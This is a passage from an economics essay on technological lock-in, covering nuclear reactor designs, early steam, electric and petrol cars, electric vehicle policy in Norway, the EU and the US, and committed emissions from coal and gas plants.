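Canada kept its heavy-water design. It had worked with heavy water since the Second World War, its reactors ran on natural uranium and so didn't depend on foreign enrichment plants, and Ontario's public utility kept ordering them. Canada later sold Candu reactors to several countries, including South Korea and Romania. A technology can apparently survive for decades in a large enough protected market after most of the world has adopted an alternative, much as Australia's separate track gauges did.

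### What the cost estimates showed

Engineers compared the designs before utilities committed themselves, but their results conflicted. In 1954 Theodore Stern summarised studies of several types, in which a boiling-water reactor was cheapest at 6.4 mills per kilowatt-hour, followed by a fast breeder (a reactor with no moderator that makes more fuel than it burns) at 6.5, a pressurised-water reactor at 6.8 and a sodium-cooled graphite reactor at 10.3. Stern warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 "may not be out of the margin of uncertainty".

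Three years later J. A. Lane compared seven types, including two kinds of light-water reactor, and his cost estimates ranged from 4.7 to 14.7 mills. Light water did poorly, but the estimates for it assumed small plants, and nearly everyone then believed that larger plants would produce cheaper power. Part of the gap may therefore reflect size rather than design. The same year, Canadian and American executives debated natural and enriched uranium in the trade journal *Nucleonics* without settling the matter.

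None of these numbers came from running a fleet of full-size power stations. A careful buyer could not have used them to determine which design was best, and they gave no strong reason to drop all but one.

### Why an untried design stays untried

Cowan models the choice as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in probability theory. A gambler faces a slot machine with several arms, each with its own unknown odds, and pulls one arm at a time. The gambler tries to maximise total expected winnings, with later winnings counting for less. Every pull earns something and gives information, but only about the arm pulled.

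Suppose each light-water plant is worth 5 to its owner, in any unit of money. A rival design has a 10% chance of being worth 8 and a 90% chance of being worth 3, and building one plant would reveal which. The rival's expected value is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.5, so a utility that needs one plant buys light water. The next utility makes the same choice for the same reason, so nobody learns whether the rival is worth 8.

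A buyer who needs many plants has more reason to experiment. A buyer who tries the rival first gives up an average of 1.5 (5 − 3.5) on that plant but, if the trial succeeds, gains 3 on every later one. For N plants, the expected gain is 0.3 × (N − 1) − 1.5, which is positive only when N is greater than 6. Now suppose that experience raises the value of a light-water plant from 5 to 6, while the rival's value stays the same. The expected gain becomes 0.2 × (N − 1) − 2.5, and a trial is worthwhile only for a buyer who needs at least 14 plants.

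Few American utilities came near either number. Gillespie and colleagues found that about half of those that invested in nuclear power bought one reactor, and another quarter bought two. For a country that will build 100 plants, the original trial has an expected gain of 28.2. This supports public funding for demonstration plants, since most of the benefit goes to others when a utility pays for a trial alone.

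The example understates the difficulty of experimenting, because it assumes that one plant is enough to show how good a design is. A real first plant may perform badly for reasons that have little to do with its design. Similarly, a good arm in the bandit problem can give poor results several times in a row, and even a player using the best possible strategy may then abandon it permanently.

Liebowitz and Margolis would presumably call this result second-degree path dependence, a regrettable choice that nobody could have recognised as wrong at the time. That seems right if the trials were not worth their cost. But if a government could have seen that the trials were worthwhile and did not run them, the error was avoidable, even though nobody knew which design was better.

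### Whether light water was the worse choice

The AEC did run trials, paying for a series of experimental reactors and then sharing the cost of demonstration plants with utilities. According to Gillespie and colleagues, light-water reactors were the most economical and reliable in both programmes. The heavy-water, sodium-graphite, organic-cooled and fast breeder plants did worse, and after a second round of disappointing demonstrations the AEC put most of its effort into light water. Some of the fuel in one breeder, Fermi 1 near Detroit, melted in 1966.

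The poor results from rival designs' demonstration plants are the best evidence that light water did not win by accident, but the contest was uneven. The Navy had already paid for years of work on light water, while most rivals had a single demonstration plant. With so little testing, an inherently worse design would be hard to tell apart from a less developed one.

Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had become dominant. He accepts that nobody can prove light water inferior by that standard, so he offers indirect evidence. Up to 1987, heavy-water reactors had run closer to full capacity than light-water reactors. Light water's average is much higher when each country is given equal weight, mostly because of very good results in Belgium and Sweden, but it is still below heavy water's. The figures are not adjusted for differences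 in regulation.

Gas cooling has a mixed record. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors became reliable only after delays and repairs that no utility would have accepted in advance. In the United States, General Atomic sold several large gas-cooled reactors in the early 1970s, but the buyers cancelled every order. Cowan notes that three of the six buyers were planning light-water plants at the same time and went ahead with those.

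Cowan relies on learning to explain how light water pulled ahead, and he cites Martin Zimmerman's estimate that completing a first plant cuts the cost of later ones by 12% and completing a second cuts it by another 4%. But actual construction costs in the United States rose as the industry gained experience, which Gillespie and colleagues call a "reverse learning curve". They connect the rise with construction delays, to which larger and more complex designs, stricter safety rules and inexperienced owners probably all contributed.

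Arnulf Grubler found in a 2010 study that construction costs per kilowatt also rose in France, where learning should have lowered them most clearly because one national utility built long series of similar pressurised-water reactors. Later figures from the French national audit office showed a gentler increase, but still not the steady fall that a simple learning curve predicts.

Rising costs make it harder to believe that light-water reactors became dominant because each plant made the next one cheaper. Learning may still have kept costs from rising faster, and operators certainly became better at keeping plants running. But utilities' confidence in the technology probably mattered more than any savings from learning, since they could visit a working plant, hire people who had run one and expect a regulator to understand the design.

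Cowan's explanation of how light-water reactors became dominant is therefore much stronger than the case that they displaced a better design. The same was true of David's history of the keyboard.

### Licences, fuel and trained staff

Regulators developed safety rules around the light-water design that companies were already building. Lindberg argues that this puts other designs at a disadvantage, especially in countries that follow the American approach of setting detailed requirements. For example, a rule about emergency cooling water has little relevance to a reactor with no water in its core. The applicant must either show how the rule applies or ask for an exemption, and the regulator needs staff who can evaluate the response. The first applicant pays for much of this work, which also benefits later applicants.

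Fuel supply also makes it hard to switch from light-water reactors to other designs. Operators of light-water reactors around the world buy uranium at similar enrichments from an established set of suppliers. Several newer designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5% and 20% uranium-235. Enrichment companies have little incentive to build HALEU plants until these reactors exist, nor do utilities have much incentive to order the reactors until they can buy the fuel.

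In 2020 the United States had no domestic supply of HALEU. TerraPower needed HALEU for its first reactor and had been counting on Russia, the only commercial source. After Russia invaded Ukraine, TerraPower announced a delay of at least two years.

Expertise also built up around light-water reactors. The Navy trained thousands of reactor operators, many of whom went on to civilian plants, and it brought a third manufacturer, Combustion Engineering, into light-water work by ordering a submarine reactor from it. What counts as waste also depends partly on the reactor. Lindberg notes that current practice classes 96% of spent fuel as waste, although other reactor types could use it.

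Lindberg finds no push towards other reactor types after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 (the latter a water-cooled graphite reactor of Soviet design). Governments instead demanded changes to existing plants or stopped building new ones. A utility that loses faith in one kind of reactor can build a gas plant, and Lindberg thinks a collapse of confidence in light water would more likely end nuclear power than redirect it.

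Competing designs also had few chances to enter the market. American utilities bought all their commercial reactors of that era between 1963 and 1975, and the plants then ran for decades. In 1985, almost nobody in the United States was ordering reactors of any kind.

### Kemmerer 1 and Long Mott

Two American projects are now trying to build alternatives to light-water reactors. One is Kemmerer 1 in Wyoming, TerraPower's sodium-cooled fast reactor, which received a construction permit from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on 4 March 2026. POWER Magazine's *A Historic First* calls this the first approval of a commercial design other than light water in more than 40 years. The reactor will produce 345 megawatts, and a store of molten salt can raise the plant's output to 500 megawatts for a few hours. The sodium coolant stays at low pressure, so a leak would have little force to spread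 radioactive material, but sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water.

Construction of TerraPower's Kemmerer 1 officially began on 23 April. According to POWER Magazine's *TerraPower’s Kemmerer 1 Enters Construction* (2026), the Department of Energy chose the project in 2020, promised up to $2 billion and required private investors to match it. In 2021 TerraPower planned to open the plant in 2028 and estimated the total cost at about $4 billion. It now expects to finish building by February 2031.

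On 9 November the NRC issued a permit for a gas-cooled plant, the Long Mott Generating Station in Texas. The chemical company Dow would use its four 80-megawatt reactors to supply electricity and steam to a factory. The reactors, developed by X-energy, use helium as the coolant and graphite as the moderator. Their fuel is in small particles whose coatings hold in radioactive material at very high temperatures. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that the design is expected to need an emergency planning zone of 400 metres, against 16 kilometres for a conventional light-water plant. The NRC (2026) describes the permit as its third for an advanced reactor that year.

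These permits are evidence that licensing does not make a change of design impossible. The NRC finished its technical review of Kemmerer in under 18 months, nine months sooner than it had first estimated, and kept to an 18-month schedule for Long Mott. Congress had helped by directing the agency, in laws passed in 2019 and 2024, to develop rules suited to many kinds of reactor. Kemmerer still needed four exemptions, for matters including fuel handling and the analysis of emergency core cooling. TerraPower also separated the reactor from the turbines and salt tanks, which by its own account put about two-thirds of the plant under Wyoming's oversight instead of the NRC's.

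The permits do not establish that either design works well or cheaply. The NRC stated that its Kemmerer decision "does not constitute approval of the design", and both plants still need a separate operating licence. Dow has not yet decided to build. Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit* reports that the company expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, and full construction would need a final decision after that. When Dow chose the site in 2023, it expected construction to begin in 2026 and end by 2030, according to the American Nuclear Society's *X-energy, Dow apply to build an advanced reactor project in Texas*. It now expects to start up the plant in the early 2030s.

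China has gone further with gas cooling. Its demonstration plant at Shidaowan, which has two reactors fuelled with pebbles like X-energy's, entered commercial service in December 2023, eleven years after construction began. In tests that year, engineers cut the power to the cooling systems and both reactors cooled down without emergency intervention. These tests are direct evidence, at least for reactors of this size, of the safety advantage that supporters claim. China is also developing sodium-cooled fast reactors and has run a small experimental reactor with molten-salt fuel. But nearly all the reactors it is building for ordinary power supply are pressurised-water designs.

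The two American plants would together produce 665 megawatts, less than 1% of the capacity of the country's existing fleet, which is all light water. In bandit terms, the government is helping to pay for the first pull of two neglected arms. Rising demand for electricity, partly from data centres, has also made buyers more willing to try them. One pull of each arm will give little evidence of which technology is better. The two newest light-water reactors in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened about seven years late and at more than twice their original budget, even though the industry had six decades of experience with the technology. If Kemmerer 1 also runs late, that alone will not show that sodium cooling is the worse choice.

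## The petrol car and the roads built for it

American utilities ordered light-water reactors before anyone had run a large one. Early car buyers had better evidence, because steam, electric and petrol cars shared the streets. In the United States petrol began in third place. Foreman-Peck, in *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, gives these figures from the 1900 census:

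| Type | Cars made | Share | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1,681 | 40% | $682 |
| Electric | 1,575 | 38% | $1,822 |
| Petrol | 936 | 22% | $938 |

By 1914, Gizmodo reports, about 99% of the 568,000 cars made in the country had internal combustion engines.

Each type had its uses at first. According to IEEE's *The Rise and Fall of Early Electric Cars* (2025), wealthy motorists typically owned several types of car. Electric cars were quiet, clean and easy to start, which suited short trips in town. Steam cars used a familiar technology and needed no gearbox, but Invention & Technology's *Why Internal Combustion?* notes that a driver could wait up to twenty minutes for one to start. Petrol cars were noisy and smelly, and the hand crank that started them could kick back and break an arm.

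Steam cars failed first. The light American models burned petrol to boil water, which used more fuel than burning it inside the engine. In a 1902 American trial, steam cars averaged 8.4 miles per gallon and petrol cars 16.1. With petrol at about 12 cents a gallon, a steam car cost 0.68 cents more per mile to fuel. It was $256 cheaper to buy, but the extra fuel cost cancelled that saving after about 37,000 miles. In Europe, where Foreman-Peck thinks petrol cost perhaps twice as much, the saving was gone after about 19,000 miles. As cars became reliable enough to cover such distances, the lower purchase price, which had been steam's main attraction, stopped being an advantage.

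### Range, price and the electric starter

Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen, economic historians at Lund University, challenged the usual explanation that the electric car lost to the petrol car because it cost too much and could not go far enough. Their 2021 paper in the journal Nature Energy, titled *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption of electric and gasoline cars*, uses data on more than 36,000 passenger car models made in the United States between 1895 and 1942.

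Estimates of early electric cars' range vary widely. Foreman-Peck says that those of the late 1890s needed recharging every 16 miles. *Car Wars* (Rhodes, 2014), a history from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, gives 40 to 60 miles on good, flat roads. *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, Taalbi and Nielsen's Scientific American article about their own study, puts the average at about 90 miles in the 1910s. Better batteries explain some of the difference.

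Petrol and electric cars had similar ranges, according to Anthropocene's *Q* (2021), a magazine article on the research. But a driver could refill a petrol tank from a can in minutes, while a battery took hours to recharge. This made petrol cars more useful for touring the countryside, which is what many rich early buyers wanted a car for.

Taalbi and Nielsen found that electric cars cost more than petrol cars mainly because makers aimed them at affluent buyers. They also found that electric and petrol cars with similar performance and other features cost about the same. Electric cars were therefore not poor value, but that did not help a family that could afford only a basic car. Ford sold the Model T for about $850 in 1908 and $600 by 1912, and no electric car could compete with it in the mass market.

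The electric starter, which Cadillac introduced in 1912, removed the danger and effort of cranking, but it came too late to explain how petrol took the lead. Rhodes reports that petrol was already ahead in September 1902, according to the trade journal *Motor World*. The starter and the Model T help explain why electric cars lost their remaining customers.

Expectations mattered too. Thomas Edison announced in 1901 that he was close to a breakthrough in batteries, but the improved battery did not properly reach the market until 1909. David Kirsch, a historian of the electric car, argues that many people put off buying an electric car while they waited for it, or bought a petrol car instead. The Electric Vehicle Company planned 12,000 electric taxis for American cities, but it built about 2,000 and defaulted in 1907. Kirsch thinks this failure damaged the reputation of electric cars for years.

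### Electricity supply

Taalbi and Nielsen combined their data on car models with local information about roads, petrol and electricity generation to build a statistical model of how manufacturers chose an engine. Makers of electric cars tended to be in counties where electricity had arrived early and capacity was growing fast. Paved roads also favoured electric cars, whose heavy batteries made them hard to drive on poor rural surfaces.

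Taalbi and Nielsen then used the model to simulate a history in which the United States reached its 1917 or 1922 level of electrification in 1902. Electric cars would probably have become the main type, especially in cities. In *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, a commentary on the study, Bakker (2021) puts their market share at 68–79% if the grid had developed twenty years earlier. Taalbi and Nielsen think the most plausible result would have been electric cars in cities and petrol cars in the countryside.

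The simulation shows that electricity supply could have mattered a great deal, but its exact market shares should be treated with caution. Firms that already intended to build electric cars had good reason to settle in cities with plenty of power. If they did, the link between location and engine type overstates the effect of supply. The simulation also assumes that the grid arrived twenty years earlier but does not account for who would have paid for it. Private utilities found households unprofitable, and most American homes still had poor electricity or none in the early 1930s.

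A comparison of Britain and Germany partly fits Taalbi and Nielsen's argument. In 1905, London used only a fifth as much electric power per head as Berlin. Of the firms that began making cars between 1895 and 1904, 6% in Britain chose electricity, compared with 13% in Germany, though 85% of the German firms chose petrol. Good supply in the cities seems to have helped electric cars, but not enough for them to prevail over petrol.

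Foreman-Peck argues from the international record that petrol cars did not beat steam cars by chance. If steam had had an even chance in each of four countries (the United States, Britain, France and Germany), and the contests had been independent, it would have lost all four only 6.25% of the time. But the contests were not independent. American firms copied European engines, and Henry Ford studied a part from a crashed French car to learn why its steel was so strong. The four countries also all lacked charging points in their villages, so the similar results could reflect missing infrastructure as well as a better engine.

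His argument about timing is stronger. American makers largely gave up steam between 1900 and 1904, before mass production made petrol cars cheap. That sequence does not fit well with Arthur's model, in which economies of scale magnify a small accident. Petrol seems to have won for good reasons under the conditions of about 1900, and it then kept its lead after those conditions changed. The electricity grid spread during the following decades, but carmakers did not return to electric cars. By then they had factories, suppliers and customers for petrol cars, which were also far cheaper.

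### Engines, streets and towns

Much of what protected the petrol car lay outside the car industry. *Escaping Lock-in* (Cowan and Hulten, 1996) makes this point about links between industries in general. More petrol cars made it profitable to open filling stations and search for oil, which in turn made petrol cars more attractive. In the United States, more driving also raised money for more roads, because from 1956 fuel taxes went into a Highway Trust Fund that paid for the interstate highways.

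The filling stations and refineries tie drivers to the petrol engine, while the roads, and the low-density towns built around them, make drivers depend on having a car of any kind. An owner can switch engines by buying a different car, but living without a car may require a different street, or shops and a workplace closer to home.

Density explains much of the difference. If people will walk 400 metres to a bus stop, the stop serves an area of about 50 hectares. At 50 homes per hectare, that area holds 2,500 homes, but at 10 per hectare it holds only 500, and dead-end streets lengthen the walk for many of them. A suburb may therefore have too few passengers for a frequent bus service, and a poor service gives people another reason to drive.

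Streets can outlast the buildings beside them. The Great Fire of 1666 destroyed more than 13,000 houses in London, and Christopher Wren proposed a new plan with broad, straight avenues. Londoners widened some streets but rebuilt most of the city along the old lines, because thousands of people owned plots there and wanted to rebuild quickly. Pipes and cables now follow the streets too, which adds to the cost of moving a street.

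Settlement can also outlast the transport that shaped it. Los Angeles closed its last streetcar line in 1963, but in *Vestiges of Transit* (2019), Leah Brooks and Byron Lutz found that land near the former lines was still more densely built up decades later, and that zoning rules had helped preserve the pattern. In *Portage and Path Dependence* (2012), Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin found a longer-lasting effect in the American South and East, where many towns grew up at places where traders had to carry boats and cargo around rapids. That trade ended long ago, but the sites still have unusually large populations.

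Both studies show that people and buildings tend to stay where an earlier form of transport put them, though neither concerns car suburbs, which are too young to have outlived the car. New construction can follow a different pattern without altering the old one. In *A Century of Sprawl in the United States* (2015), Christopher Barrington-Leigh and Adam Millard-Ball measured how well connected American streets are. Streets in new developments became less connected for most of the twentieth century, until about 1994, and then began to improve, but the dead-end streets of earlier decades remained in use.

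Housing changes far more slowly than vehicles. The United States has roughly 145 million homes and builds about 1.4 million a year. Even if every new home replaced an old one, the housing stock would take about a century to turn over, and most new homes add to it instead.

Electric cars use the same roads, garages and car parks as petrol cars, and the main new equipment they need is chargers. This makes it much easier to replace the petrol engine than to change the settlement pattern. A complete switch to electric cars could leave that pattern in place, so people would be just as dependent on driving.

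### What carmakers invent

A carmaker's research can also keep it on an established path. *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, Journal of Political Economy, 2016) uses patent records for individual firms in the car industry, covering 80 countries and several decades. It counts patents on internal combustion engines as "dirty" and patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as "clean". Fuel prices and taxes differ between countries, and firms depend on different markets, so the researchers could compare how firms responded to different prices.

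Firms facing higher fuel prices, including taxes, produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. Firms that had done more clean research in the past also tended to do more of it later, and the same was true of dirty research. Other firms' inventions had a similar effect.

A calculation shows why such a history is hard to overcome. Suppose a firm has 90 dirty patents and 10 clean ones, and its new patents divide in proportion to the old. Clean patents then stay at 10% of the total indefinitely. Now suppose a fuel tax makes each existing clean patent count twice in the division. On average, the firm needs another 1,520 patents before it has as many clean patents as dirty ones. If the tax makes each clean patent count three times, the firm needs 440. A firm that starts with 30 clean patents and 70 dirty ones needs only about 230, even if clean patents count just twice.

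The arithmetic is cruder than the paper's own simulation of the carbon taxes that would let clean technology overtake dirty technology. Patents are also an imperfect guide to what people drive, because a firm can patent a battery and keep selling petrol cars. Still, the arithmetic suggests that a strong early incentive can save a lot of time, and that a tax can be working long before the clean stock overtakes the dirty one.

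### How long the fleet takes to change

Even when a good alternative is on sale, the number of vehicles already in use limits how quickly it can replace them. The United States has about 300 million vehicles and buys about 16 million new ones a year. By the turnover rule, replacing them all would take 300 ÷ 16, or about 19 years, even if every new vehicle sold from tomorrow were electric.

Sales rarely change that abruptly. The table compares an immediate switch with one in which the electric share of sales rises steadily from 10% to 100% over 15 years. It assumes that the fleet stays the same size, contains no electric vehicles at the start, and retires its oldest vehicles first.

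| Years from start | Electric share of fleet, immediate switch | Electric share of fleet, 15-year switch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | 7% |
| 10 | 53% | 21% |
| 15 | 80% | 44% |
| 20 | 100% | 70% |
| 30 | 100% | 98% |

With the gradual switch, dealers sell the last petrol car in year 15 and its owner scraps it in year 34. In a real fleet, some cars crash early and others run for more than 19 years, so some petrol cars would remain after year 34. If every car had the same chance of retirement each year regardless of age, 36% of the original fleet would still be on the road after 19 years. Real fleets fall somewhere between this case and one in which every car lasts exactly 19 years.

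A government can speed up the replacement of petrol cars by paying people to scrap old cars or by making petrol cars expensive to run. Either measure leaves poorer drivers, who mostly buy used cars, with fewer to choose from.

### Norway

Norway has gone furthest in switching new car sales to electric. MojaNorwegia's *Norway One Step Away from Another Record* (2026) reports that electric cars made up 97.7% of new registrations in November 2026 and 98% in the year to date, up from 64.5% in 2021.

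Norway's car fleet is far behind its new car sales in switching to electric. In September 2024 the country's road traffic information council counted about 754,000 electric cars among roughly 2.8 million, or 27%, just enough to overtake petrol cars. Buyers registered 331,000 new cars in 2025 and the first eleven months of 2026, nearly all of them electric. Allowing for scrapped cars, that suggests an electric share of somewhat more than a third by late 2026, with most older cars still running on petrol or diesel.

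Several policies produced the change in sales:

- Norway began exempting electric cars from its purchase tax in 1990 and from value-added tax, which is 25%, in 2001.
- Petrol and diesel cars paid heavy purchase taxes that rose with weight and emissions, so an electric car could cost its buyer less even when it cost more to make.
- Electric cars paid nothing, or a reduced rate, for toll roads, ferries and public parking, and in many places they could use bus lanes.
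- The state helped pay for charging stations, including fast chargers along the main roads.
- In 2017 parliament set a goal that all new cars should be free of exhaust emissions by 2025, but did not ban the alternatives.

The effect of the chargers is the best documented. Delacrétaz, Lanz and van Dijk (2022), in *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision*, studied 422 Norwegian municipalities from 2010 to 2017. They compared electric car sales in municipalities that had just received their first charging stations with sales in a weighted mix of other municipalities, to estimate what sales would have been without the stations. Their results support paying for chargers early, while few people own electric cars. Private operators have least reason to build them at that stage, much like the utilities that neglected American households a century ago.

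Norway's tax exemptions for electric cars had little visible effect for two decades, until carmakers sold electric models that ordinary drivers wanted. Norway could keep the exemptions that long because it is rich, gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower, and has no large carmaker to protect. Other countries may find the same policy harder to sustain.

Norway is now withdrawing some of the support. The government has proposed that from January 2027 the value-added tax exemption should cover only the first 150,000 kroner of a car's price instead of 300,000, which would raise the cost to the buyer by as much as 37,500 kroner. Earlier changes strongly affected when people bought cars. Buyers registered 35,188 cars in December 2025, just before new tax rules took effect, and 2,218 the next month. But sales so far in 2026 are 5% ahead of the year before, and almost no buyers have returned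 to petrol.

### Rules in Europe and the United States

A European Union regulation adopted in 2023 requires new cars and vans sold from 2035 to emit no carbon dioxide from the exhaust. If cars last about 15 years, the rule would remove nearly all petrol and diesel vehicles from the roads by 2050, the EU's target date for climate neutrality.

Within three years, the European Commission proposed lowering the 2035 target for cars from a 100% cut in emissions, measured against 2021, to 90%. On 4 November 2026 the European Parliament's environment committee voted 48 to 30 to lower it further, to 87.5%. Yeni Şafak's *EU Parliament panel backs lower 2035 car emissions target* reports that credits for low-carbon steel made in the EU would cover another 7.5 percentage points. The committee would also count as zero-emission vehicles that run only on certain renewable and low-carbon fuels.

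A cut of 87.5% would let one new car in eight emit as much as the 2021 average, or one in four emit half as much, as some hybrids might. Most of the shift away from combustion engines would still happen, but carmakers would have a reason to keep developing them. The change is not yet law. Motor1's *EU Softens 2035 Combustion Engine Ban, Giving Carmakers More Breathing Room* (2026) explains that the full Parliament was due to vote in December before negotiating with national governments, and that the 100% target remains in force until they finish.

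The United States has reversed its policy on carbon dioxide from vehicles. Its standards rested on a 2009 finding by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health or welfare. *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that the EPA rescinded this finding on 12 February 2026 and abolished the standards for cars and trucks, including those for model years back to 2012, with effect from 20 April. Limits on traditional pollutants such as nitrogen oxides stayed in place. Congress had already ended the federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers of new electric cars in September 2025.

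The courts could still restore the finding. Massachusetts, California and other states sued in March, and their case was still pending on 19 November (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). In October, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the repeal during a separate challenge by young plaintiffs (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding*).

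The 2009 finding lasted about 16 years, less than the 19 years the American fleet takes to turn over. A carmaker planning a new engine or battery factory has to judge whether the rules will last as long as the investment. Norway has also changed its tax breaks many times, but they have favoured electric cars since 1990, long enough for buyers, dealers and charging companies to rely on them.

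## Coal and gas power stations

Coal and gas plants usually run for about 40 years, roughly twice as long as it takes to replace the American car fleet. A plant that opened in 2026 would still be burning fuel in 2065. Unruh called the persistence of fossil fuel systems "carbon lock-in" and traced it to the way plants, grids, companies and regulators had developed together.

### Plants, utilities and regulators

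Unruh describes the growth of the American electricity system as a loop. A regulator approves a new plant, and the larger system supplies cheaper and more reliable power. Customers then use more electricity, and other industries invent appliances that need it. The regulator approves another plant to meet the extra demand. Unruh calls the machines and the organisations that govern them a "techno-institutional complex".

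Investors and officials both had reasons to favour familiar technology. Regulation made power plants an almost riskless investment, with a return of 5% to 10% before inflation, and an official who backed an unfamiliar technology could lose their post if there was a blackout. American companies also funded nearly 90% of their investment between 1952 and 1995 from their own earnings, so most of the money went back into what they already did.

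It is less clear that the loop wasted money. Unruh points to energy savings that would have paid for themselves. A British government study in 1980 found cost-effective ways to cut energy use per unit of national output by 20%. The country made those cuts, and a 1990 study then found ways to cut another 20%. Many economists reply that firms would already have made such savings if they were real, so the studies must have missed some costs. Liebowitz and Margolis made much the same argument about keyboards. Unruh offers a narrative without a formal model and doesn't resolve the dispute. His case is stronger for climate damage, which plant owners do not pay for.

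*Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) divides the problem into three parts. Infrastructural lock-in comes from equipment that burns fuel and from the pipelines, refineries and buildings that depend on it. Institutional lock-in comes from laws, subsidies and government agencies. Behavioural lock-in comes from habits and norms, such as keeping buildings at about 22°C all year.

Institutional lock-in is often deliberate. A company that gains from a subsidy will lobby to keep it, whereas nobody designed QWERTY to outlast its rivals. Habits are easier to change when something else has already disrupted them. Seto and colleagues cite a study of 14,000 people in Brussels, in which recent movers applied for energy subsidies more often than people who had lived at the same address for over three years.

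Unruh (2002) argued that escape from carbon lock-in may require forces from outside the system, but the same shock can have very different results in different countries. After the oil embargoes of the 1970s, France raised the nuclear share of its electricity from 25% in 1980 to 75% in 2012, while Britain's share rose only from 12% to 19%.

### Counting committed emissions

Committed emissions are the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will emit if it runs for its normal life. A power plant's committed emissions depend on its capacity, its remaining years, its emissions per unit of electricity and its capacity factor, which is the share of its maximum output that it actually produces.

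A 1-gigawatt coal plant with a capacity factor of 60% generates about 5.3 million megawatt-hours a year (1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.6). At 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it emits about 4.7 million tonnes a year and about 190 million tonnes over 40 years. The table gives the lifetime total, in millions of tonnes, under other assumptions.

| Lifetime | Capacity factor 40% | 60% | 80% |
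|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 63 | 95 | 126 |
| 40 years | 126 | 189 | 252 |
| 60 years | 189 | 284 | 378 |

A plant's committed emissions fall as it ages, because they include only what it has yet to emit. In 2018 the average coal plant was 11.1 years old in China and 39.6 in the United States (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019, *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*). If it ran for 40 years, the plant in the example would still have about 137 million tonnes to emit at the Chinese average age, but only about 2 million at the American one.

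Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Damon Matthews published the first global estimate of committed emissions in 2010. They used the ages of power plants, vehicles and other equipment in each country, assumed that everything would run for its expected lifetime, and added up the emissions. The total was 496 billion tonnes (gigatonnes, or Gt), with a range of 282 to 701, and nearly half came from power plants. The commitment was still growing. Power Technology reports a later estimate that the fossil fuel plants built in 2012 would emit about 19 Gt over their lives, more than the 14 Gt that all the plants then running emitted that year.

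Tong and colleagues repeated the exercise with equipment in service at the end of 2018. They assumed that power plants and industrial boilers would last 40 years and cars 15, and that each kind of equipment would be used as heavily as in the past. Existing equipment would emit 658 Gt, with electricity accounting for 54% and China for 41%. Power plants that companies were planning or building would add 188 Gt, for a total of 846 Gt. The remaining carbon budget, the amount the world could still emit with a 50% to 66% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, was 420 to 580 Gt. For 2°C it was 1,170 to 1,500 Gt.

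The 1.5°C budget has since shrunk. The Global Carbon Project (2025), an international group that tracks emissions, put it at 170 Gt. Its 2026 report lowers the figure to 150 Gt, less than four years of emissions at the current rate, according to dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026). The 658 Gt estimated for 2018 is more than four times that. The comparison is rough, because some of the 658 Gt is already in the atmosphere and new plants have opened since. Still, nothing suggests that emissions from existing equipment would fit within the budget if it ran as usual.

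Committed emissions depend heavily on that last condition, because nothing physically requires a plant to run for 40 years. The total for existing equipment is roughly 200 Gt if power plants and industry have lifetimes of 20 years and capacity factors of 20%, and almost 1,500 Gt if those figures are 60 years and 80%. Tong and colleagues think the low end would probably leave many owners unable to recover their investment. Between these extremes, each five-year change in plant life shifts the total by about 70 to 100 Gt. The estimates are best read as a measure of how much early closure, lighter use or carbon capture a climate target would require. Meeting the 1.5°C budget of 2019 would have required lifetimes below 25 years or capacity factors below 30%.

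### Who pays for early closure

Closing a plant early can cause two kinds of loss, which Seto and colleagues call "stranded investment" and "stranded profit". The first is the construction cost that the owner has not yet recovered, and the second is the earnings the owner expected after recovering it. Suppose the 1-gigawatt plant cost $2 billion and its owner recovers an equal share each year for 40 years. Closing it after 25 years would strand $750 million of investment and avoid about 71 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, a loss of about $11 per tonne avoided.

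Global figures also favour closing power plants early over scrapping cars. Tong and colleagues valued the world's fossil-fuelled power and industrial equipment at roughly $5 trillion. Its committed emissions are 519 Gt, so the equipment is worth about $10 per tonne. For transport the figure is about $230 per tonne, because vehicles are expensive and short-lived.

Closing a plant early means paying for a replacement as well as losing the original investment. As in the sunk-cost example at the start, the full cost of building and running the new plant has to compete with only the running cost of the old one. One assessment that Seto and colleagues review found that displacing an existing coal plant could require a carbon price of up to $100 per tonne, compared with over $1,000 for petrol cars already on the road.

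When a power station closes early in a competitive electricity market, its shareholders normally bear the loss. Where a regulator sets prices, as in much of the United States, customers often go on paying for a plant after it closes. Some states let the utility refinance the unpaid balance with low-interest bonds, which lowers the cost to customers. If a government compensates the owner, taxpayers bear that cost.

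Germany compensated the owners of coal plants for closing them. Its 2020 law to end coal power by 2038 set aside up to €4.35 billion for the two main operators of plants burning lignite, a soft brown coal. For plants burning hard coal, it held auctions in which owners bid the payment they would accept for closing, and the lowest bids won. The first auction closed 4.8 gigawatts of capacity at an average of about €66,000 per megawatt. One winner was Moorburg in Hamburg, a 1.6-gigawatt plant that had cost about €3 billion and had been in commercial operation for less than six years. At the average price, a plant of that size would receive about €106 million, less than 4% of Moorburg's construction cost. Its owner, Vattenfall, evidently expected the plant to earn very little in future, so market conditions had already caused most of the loss before the auction.

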